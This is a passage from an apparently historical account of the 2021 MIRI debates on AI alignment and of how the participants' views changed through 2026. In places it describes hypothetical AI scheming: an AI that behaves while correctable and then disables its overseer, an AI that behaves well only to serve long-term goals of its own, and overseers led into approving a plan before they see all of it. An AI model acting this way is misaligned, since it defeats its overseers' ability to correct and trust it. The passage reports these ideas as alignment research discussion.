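But Christiano thought this only replaced one question with another. He argued that if a safe AI helps create a dangerous larger system, either the supervisor failed to foresee the result or the planner ignored the supervisor's judgement, and he wanted to know which. They recorded as a crux whether aligning individual models would do much to make the larger system safe.

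They also differed about how companies would behave. Christiano expected 5–50% of investment to go to alignment, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano thought a laboratory demonstration might persuade developers to delay by a year or two. In the demonstration he described, an AI would behave well while its overseer could correct it, then disable the overseer as soon as it was able to, without any failed attempts in between. Alfour doubted that this would persuade them.

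### How the participants later described their views

When the 2021 series closed, Bensinger listed the sixteen questions on which he thought people in the field disagreed most. *What is AI alignment about?* (2022), a blog post from the next day, reprints the full list. Nine of the questions concern the path to AGI, including how far away it was, whether it would come from scaled-up systems like GPT-3, and whether there would be warning shots. Others concern who would build it and whether to plan for one decisive act or for gradual regulation.

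Only two of Bensinger's questions are about alignment itself. He asked whether alignment is hard in the way that writing a secure operating system that works the first time is, or more like the engineering of the Manhattan Project. He also asked which research might help. His list did not include whether AI would understand human values, which people were arguing about a year and a half later.

In the discussion that MIRI hosted at the close of the series, the participants also disagreed about how to think about the future. Christiano said he considered a broad range of possible futures and estimated probabilities. He thought Yudkowsky relied instead on strong regularities that should hold in every plausible future, and that he oversold this method. But Christiano suspected that the two of them differed even more in how they communicated.

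Soares replied that people who describe a future only by its features can combine incompatible ones, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both even and odd. He asked for a full description of one hopeful future. Shah said he had given a fairly concrete answer every time Yudkowsky asked for one.

Shah also explained that he valued oversight because, when he imagined overseers who knew everything an AI knew, he could no longer think of a plausible way for the AI to cause a disaster. A reader suggested one, in which the overseers learn the attractive parts of a plan first and approve it before they discover the rest. Shah did not think such complete oversight was realistic, and had used it only to show what better oversight could achieve.

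Of the participants, the MIRI researchers have changed their main conclusion least. In April 2023 Bensinger called the situation extremely dire but not hopeless, and said he would be optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. He thought researchers understood how to align AI hardly any better than they had ten years earlier. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still expected current methods to lead to disaster.

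Shah also seems to have changed his view little. His later remarks to Wiblin are close to what he told Yudkowsky in 2021, that trained behaviour might or might not carry over safely.

Ngo has changed his approach more visibly. In 2021 he compared Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism to loosely defined theories from social science. By August 2026 he was arguing in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning they apply to agents of any size. He therefore thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help with technical alignment. He now trusts a general theory of agents more than he did in 2021, but he looks for that theory in different places from Yudkowsky, and it may not lead to the same conclusions.

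Christiano has moved towards Yudkowsky on how fast AI will improve. He lost the Olympiad bet and has raised his probability of a fast takeoff.

His account of what could go wrong changed less during 2022. In December he told Alfour that the two most important ways supervision could fail were poor evaluation and an AI that behaves well only to serve its own long-term goals. He had already acknowledged both dangers that June in his reply to Yudkowsky's list.
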